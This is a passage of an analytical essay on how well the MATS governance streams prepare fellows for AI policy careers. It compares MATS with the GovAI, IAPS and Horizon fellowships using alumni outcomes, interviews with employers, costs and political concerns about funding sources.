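Skill narrowly comes first on the list, although the commentary on the survey describes connections and a better CV as dominating it. Connections, CVs and references together outnumber skill. How well those three would transfer to policy depends on the mentor. A reference from a well-known interpretability researcher should help at an AI company, but perhaps not much in a legislator's office.

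In *Apply by Jun. 7*, an advertisement for the autumn cohort, Dhan (2026) reports on behalf of MATS that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded AI safety start-ups that are still active. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* reports a preliminary share similar to the 80%, based on an outside dataset of alumni from nine fellowships. Neither share is broken down by track. The MATS cut-off also excludes everyone who first joined in Winter 2024-25, including that cohort's eight governance and strategy fellows, because the cohort ended in March 2025. The 80% therefore covers very few governance fellows, and it would barely have changed if all of them had left the field.

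Individual careers are somewhat more informative. Naci Cankaya studied AI hardware and supply chains with Baker at MATS and now works on verification at MIRI, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. The governance streams are meant to lead to careers like this, although Cankaya also had a mentor at SPAR, another research programme.

Other alumni reached policy work after technical mentoring. According to MATS, Thomas Larsen had technical mentors in two cohorts, worked at MIRI, founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organisation, and is now at the AI Futures Project. Joseph Bloom studied interpretability under Neel Nanda and leads the model transparency team at the UK AI Security Institute. Lisa Thiergart worked as a fellow on a 2023 paper about steering language models by changing their internal activity, and less than two years later was mentoring MATS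 fellows in governance.

These careers make it hard to say what a governance stream adds. Bloom's job is in government but is technical, and the institute presumably wanted someone who understood how models work internally. An interpretability stream may be better preparation for that job than a policy one. Larsen and Thiergart may have moved into governance because of people they met at MATS, or they might have done so anyway. If technical fellows can make the move, a governance fellow's later policy job doesn't prove that the governance mentoring led to it. MATS also chose which alumni to profile, so the examples don't show how common such moves are.

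A comparison with similar people who did not attend would help. In a few years, MATS could ask both the Summer 2026 fellows and the 63 applicants whom streams ranked for that cohort but who received no offer what they are doing. At most 18 of the 63 had chosen a policy track, however, so MATS would have to combine several cohorts to learn much about policy.

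## Does a short mentored project suit policy work?

No such comparison exists yet, so the best evidence on the format comes from people who hire for policy jobs and from programmes that train people for them in other ways. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and Horizon all run policy fellowships and publish some information about what their fellows did next. This evidence supports the mentoring more strongly than the stand-alone project.

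### The case for the format

Much of a policy researcher's skill is judgement about which questions matter and which answers a government could use. GovAI selects for this judgement when it recruits fellows. *DC Winter Fellowship 2027*, its call for a Washington cohort, describes judgement as the ability to choose between research or policy directions and good intuitions about which are feasible.

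People pick up practical policy judgment by working with someone who has it. Suppose a fellow proposes that an agency inspect every large data centre. An experienced mentor can point out in one meeting that the agency has no legal power to enter them, and the fellow learns to check an agency's powers before recommending anything. Reading could teach the same lesson, but the fellow would have to know to look for it.

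A good memo on chip exports also gives an engineer new to policy something to show employers besides a CV from another field. The mentor has watched the fellow write it and can vouch for them. MATS Research found in its interviews that safety organisations hire cautiously because they have too few senior people to train juniors. They rely most on having worked with a candidate, or on the word of a trusted colleague who has, ahead of credentials, interviews and even publications. Ordinary academic references count for little, because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

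The first IAPS cohort shows how this can work. Twelve fellows took part for three months in 2024, and three of them worked with The Future Society, the think tank Nico Miailhe founded. Two worked on the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and one ran a public consultation before the Paris AI summit. According to IAPS, all three then took jobs at The Future Society. The Future Society might have hired them anyway, but by then it had seen three months of their work.

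A MATS mentor gets similar evidence cheaply, since MATS pays the stipend. But mentors can hire only for their own organisations. Most of MATS's policy mentors work in think tanks and research groups, so the format should lead more readily to jobs there than in government. This is inferred from where the mentors work, and MATS has published no figures to check it against.

### What employers told MATS

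John Teichman conducted all 23 interviews and wrote the report, which he describes as a synthesis of impressions. The organisations included think tanks and government bodies, but the focus was mainly technical. Teichman acknowledges that fewer interviews covered governance but does not say how many, so the report's findings about policy roles come from a small group.

According to that group, governance candidates most lack knowledge of policy combined with direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist, how Congress differs from the executive branch, or how regulators make rules. A fellow could learn most of that from books. Political timing, relationships across party lines and the workings of a bureaucracy are harder to learn, and the interviewees thought people acquire them only through mentorships and internships in government settings.

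They also cared about communication, since governance staff spend much of their time explaining technical matters to non-experts in meetings, memos and briefs. People with the temperament to work with opponents, accept partial wins and persist through frustrating processes did better than some strong analysts who lacked it.

MATS Research recommended placing governance fellows directly in policy processes, through congressional offices, think tanks, government agencies or industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum. It judged such placements far more valuable than policy projects done in isolation. The recommendation is more credible because it runs against MATS's interest in thinking well of its own format. But the list includes think tanks, so a MATS fellow who sat in a mentor's Washington office and joined its meetings would already have some of what the interviewees wanted, and much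 more of it than a fellow who wrote alone in Berkeley and called the same mentor once a week.

The interviewees disagreed about how long projects should be. Some found three months too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but produce less research. Both groups were considering how to choose staff, not how long a policy project needs. Employers also wanted mentors to give each fellow a structured evaluation covering judgement, speed, communication and independence. MATS could add this with almost no extra time or money, and it would help policy fellows most where the employer already knows the mentor.

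### Objections and replies

Policy work gives slower feedback than an experiment, and if nobody adopts a proposal, the fellow never learns whether it would have worked. Because the mentor is the main judge, fellows may just learn to satisfy that one reader. The interviewees did not raise this risk, which is inferred from how MATS supervises policy work.

The best reply is that fellows can get useful criticism long before a government acts. A knowledgeable reader can tell within a week whether a draft misreads a statute or ignores an obvious objection. GovAI holds work-in-progress meetings where fellows comment on each other's research. IAPS fellows get continuing feedback from its researchers, according to Prime Progress' *2026 AI Policy Fellowship applications now open, offering $22,000*. This answers most of the objection if a programme has enough knowledgeable readers. Most MATS fellows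 are technical, so a policy fellow there probably has fewer such readers nearby.

Even a sound memo can't influence a decision that has already been made. The federal rule behind the compute structuring question disappeared in the third week of a cohort, and regulators invite comments on their own timetable. Berkeley is also far from the officials who could tell a fellow what they need. Nobody has compared the influence of fellows in Berkeley with that of fellows in Washington, so any estimate of how much the distance matters is a guess.

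Still, three months can be enough when somebody else has set the deadline. Amin Oueslati, a 2024 IAPS fellow, led The Future Society's contribution to parts of the EU code during the fellowship. Another fellow that year, Christopher Covino, wrote recommendations on guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. Both contributed to work that officials had already begun. A mentor with a role in such a process can bring a fellow into it from anywhere, while other mentors can offer only introductions. Some governance researchers do have such roles. Markus Anderljung of GovAI, for example, was a vice-chair in the drafting of the same EU code. MATS seems to accept that location matters for experienced researchers, since its new Residency offers Washington as a base (Larkin 2026, *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*).

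The format may also lead fellows to write a paper when an official needed two pages or a conversation. MATS lets policy fellows submit memos and regulatory comments, which removes part of the problem. GovAI has gone further with its Applied Track, in which fellows spend three months on projects other than research. Some of these projects are proposed by partner organisations, which have included the UK AI Security Institute. GovAI explains that some of the field's most sought-after people work in operations, communications, programme management and policy engagement.

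There is a good argument for doing research first, since a short memo is only as good as the work behind it and its author has to answer questions the memo left out. GovAI seems to agree. It directs people who want to communicate research to policymakers to its Research Track because its researchers do their own policy engagement. A public paper also lets strangers judge a newcomer's work, which a confidential memo does not. But these are weak reasons to stop once the research is done. A fellow with ten weeks could spend seven on the analysis and three turning it into a memo and briefing the people it concerns.

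Employers' wish for government experience is harder to meet, because a research fellowship takes place outside government. Newcomers also compete with people who already have that experience. Of the ten senior fellows listed in IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, nine have worked in government, the armed forces, elected politics or an international organisation. They include a former deputy assistant secretary of the US Army and a British diplomat with ten years' experience.

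A short mentored project may best suit people with government experience. They know how government works and often lack a grounding in AI, which a MATS mentor can supply. Kristina Kempkey, another of the senior fellows, has more than 20 years' experience in national security and foreign policy and has done research at MATS on subjects including AI-enabled bioterrorism. If the interviewees are right about what takes longest to learn, the format should suit an official learning about AI better than an engineer learning about government. This too is an inference, because no programme has published results comparing the two groups.

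Having attended MATS may count against a fellow in some offices because of where its funding comes from. Effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reason to work out how to do the most good, has helped to fund AI safety research. In September 2026 US officials began attacking the movement by name. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has described groups linked to the movement as part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex". MATS Research says it could not run its coming programmes without donors that include Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), which Scribner describes as linked to effective altruism.

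One case suggests that past associations can affect government appointments. In April 2026 the US Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models for the government. The department replaced Burns before onboarding was complete. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a department official described this only as a change of direction. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that the White House had realised Burns once worked for Anthropic. The case involved a former employer and a senior post, so it doesn't show that an official would reject a junior applicant over a fellowship.

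How much this harms a fellow's prospects also depends on which office they want to join. GovAI also takes money from Coefficient Giving, yet in 2025 alumni of its programmes went on to the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute. It presents its Washington fellowship as bipartisan and recruits fellows with different political views, and MATS could do the same. Voters may also not share the administration's hostility. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) cites a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. A fellow hoping to join the present administration should take the objection seriously, but it probably matters much less for one aiming at London or Brussels.

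### How other programmes do it

| Programme | Length and place | Supervision | Output | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 10 to 12 weeks in Berkeley or London, often with an extension | Mentor, usually weekly | Memo, regulatory comment, specification or paper | None for policy fellows alone |
| GovAI | Three months in London or Washington | Supervisor, weekly | Report, article, op-ed or blog post | About 60% of alumni in longer-term AI governance roles after a year |
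| IAPS | Three months, remote or in Washington | One-to-one with a policy expert | Policy brief, talk to officials or op-ed | Next steps of the 12 fellows of 2024 |
| Horizon | Six or 12 months in Washington, with a possible second term | The host office | Whatever the host's work requires | Over 90% of alumni moved into full-time policy or government roles |

GovAI is the closest comparison. It was already running mentored policy research while MATS was struggling to recruit governance mentors, and its fellows also choose their own topic, settling on one after two weeks. The 60% figure in GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) shows that people who do a three-month research project often end up in governance jobs, but not that the project got them there. GovAI received 18,000 applications in 2025 and hosted 81 fellows (74 according to its director's introduction to the same report), which is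 fewer than one for every 200 applications. People who pass that selection might well have found governance jobs without the fellowship.

GovAI also offers different surroundings from MATS. All its fellows work on AI governance alongside permanent staff who do the same, which a policy fellow at MATS can't count on. GovAI's recent changes are perhaps more informative than the 60%. In 2025 it moved its British office from Oxford to London and opened the Washington fellowship, and it has since added the Applied Track. It also lends some of its Research Scholars, who hold one-year posts, to institutions such as the British technology ministry and the OECD. The fellowship still lasts three months. After a decade in the field, GovAI has thus kept the short project, moved it closer to decision-makers and offered government experience separately, to people who stay longer.

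The 2026 IAPS fellowship began with a residency of almost two weeks in Washington, followed by ten weeks of mentored work. According to an advertisement from Rutgers, fellows collaborated on an expert's existing portfolio. This should save the time that fellows elsewhere spend finding a topic, and it makes it more likely that somebody is already waiting for the result. The short residency gives remote fellows some contacts, and MATS could try something similar for fellows whose mentors work in Washington.

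The 2024 results look good, though most of the cohort already had relevant experience. Covino was already working at the US cybersecurity agency and returned to it. Another fellow had spent over a decade as a US government analyst. The three fellows who joined The Future Society are better evidence for the format, because that organisation had supervised them.

Horizon's fellowship has no research project. Its fellows train part-time and remotely from January to March, practise skills such as memo writing, and then apply to federal agencies, congressional offices or think tanks with Horizon's help. The host directs their work and Horizon pays them. Nearly all find a host, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Horizon has placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and planned to train and place another 35 in 2026, according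 to a job advertisement on MisuJob.

This policy placement gives fellows the experience that MATS's interviewees found lacking. Horizon doesn't require applicants to have worked in policy, so newcomers can get it. But the route is slow and selective. People who applied in August 2026 will mostly start in the summer of 2027. Horizon sends its junior fellows, who typically have less than three years' experience and no doctorate, only to think tanks, so many of the people MATS attracts would not go straight into a government office through Horizon either.

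Horizon's 90% and GovAI's 60% are not directly comparable. Horizon counts any full-time job in policy or government after the fellowship. GovAI counts only longer-term roles in AI governance a year later, so its 60% excludes former fellows who were still in graduate school or had gone into technical safety. Horizon pays a mid-level fellow $130,000 plus $17,000 towards benefits for a year, while GovAI's Washington stipend is $21,000. One mid-level Horizon fellow costs as much as seven GovAI stipends, before staff and office costs. But the Horizon fellow also does a year's work for a public office or think tank, which may be worth more to the host than seven reports.

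### Taking a second fellowship

*Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* offers some evidence on whether one short project is enough to start a policy career, because it counts how many people took another fellowship afterwards. Of 647 alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS, GovAI and IAPS but not Horizon, 72 (11.1%) had taken another fellowship afterwards and 80 (12.4%) had taken one before. Christopher Clay, who compiled the figures, thought this inefficient, since all nine are meant to lead directly to a job.

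| Fellowship | People in the dataset | Took another fellowship afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15 (6.9%) |
| GovAI | 118 | 12 (10.2%) |
| ERA | 84 | 17 (20.2%) |
| Talos | 62 | 12 (19.4%) |
| IAPS | 12 | 0 |

GovAI's rate is a little higher than MATS's, but the difference amounts to a few people. Movement between governance programmes is more suggestive. Clay counted 13 moves between GovAI and ERA, nine between GovAI and IAPS, and seven between GovAI and Talos, which concentrates on placements. The counts were similar between MATS and its most closely linked programmes, but MATS has many more alumni. Policy fellows may therefore need more than one programme before they find a job.

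People who take more than one programme may also be combining them sensibly. One reader of Clay's analysis argued that a fellowship is in effect funding and mentorship for a career change, which takes some people three months and others six. In policy, it could work well to do a research project and then a placement, because the project gives the fellow a subject and the placement teaches them how an office works. The dataset doesn't show which people planned such a sequence and which took a second fellowship because nobody had hired them.

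Clay probably undercounted later fellowships. The data came only from what people had posted on LinkedIn, and some of those people were still in a fellowship and had not had time to start another. The count for IAPS is zero, for example, although one of its 2024 fellows planned to go on to a fellowship at RAND. Clay may have left that programme out, or the fellow may never have listed it.
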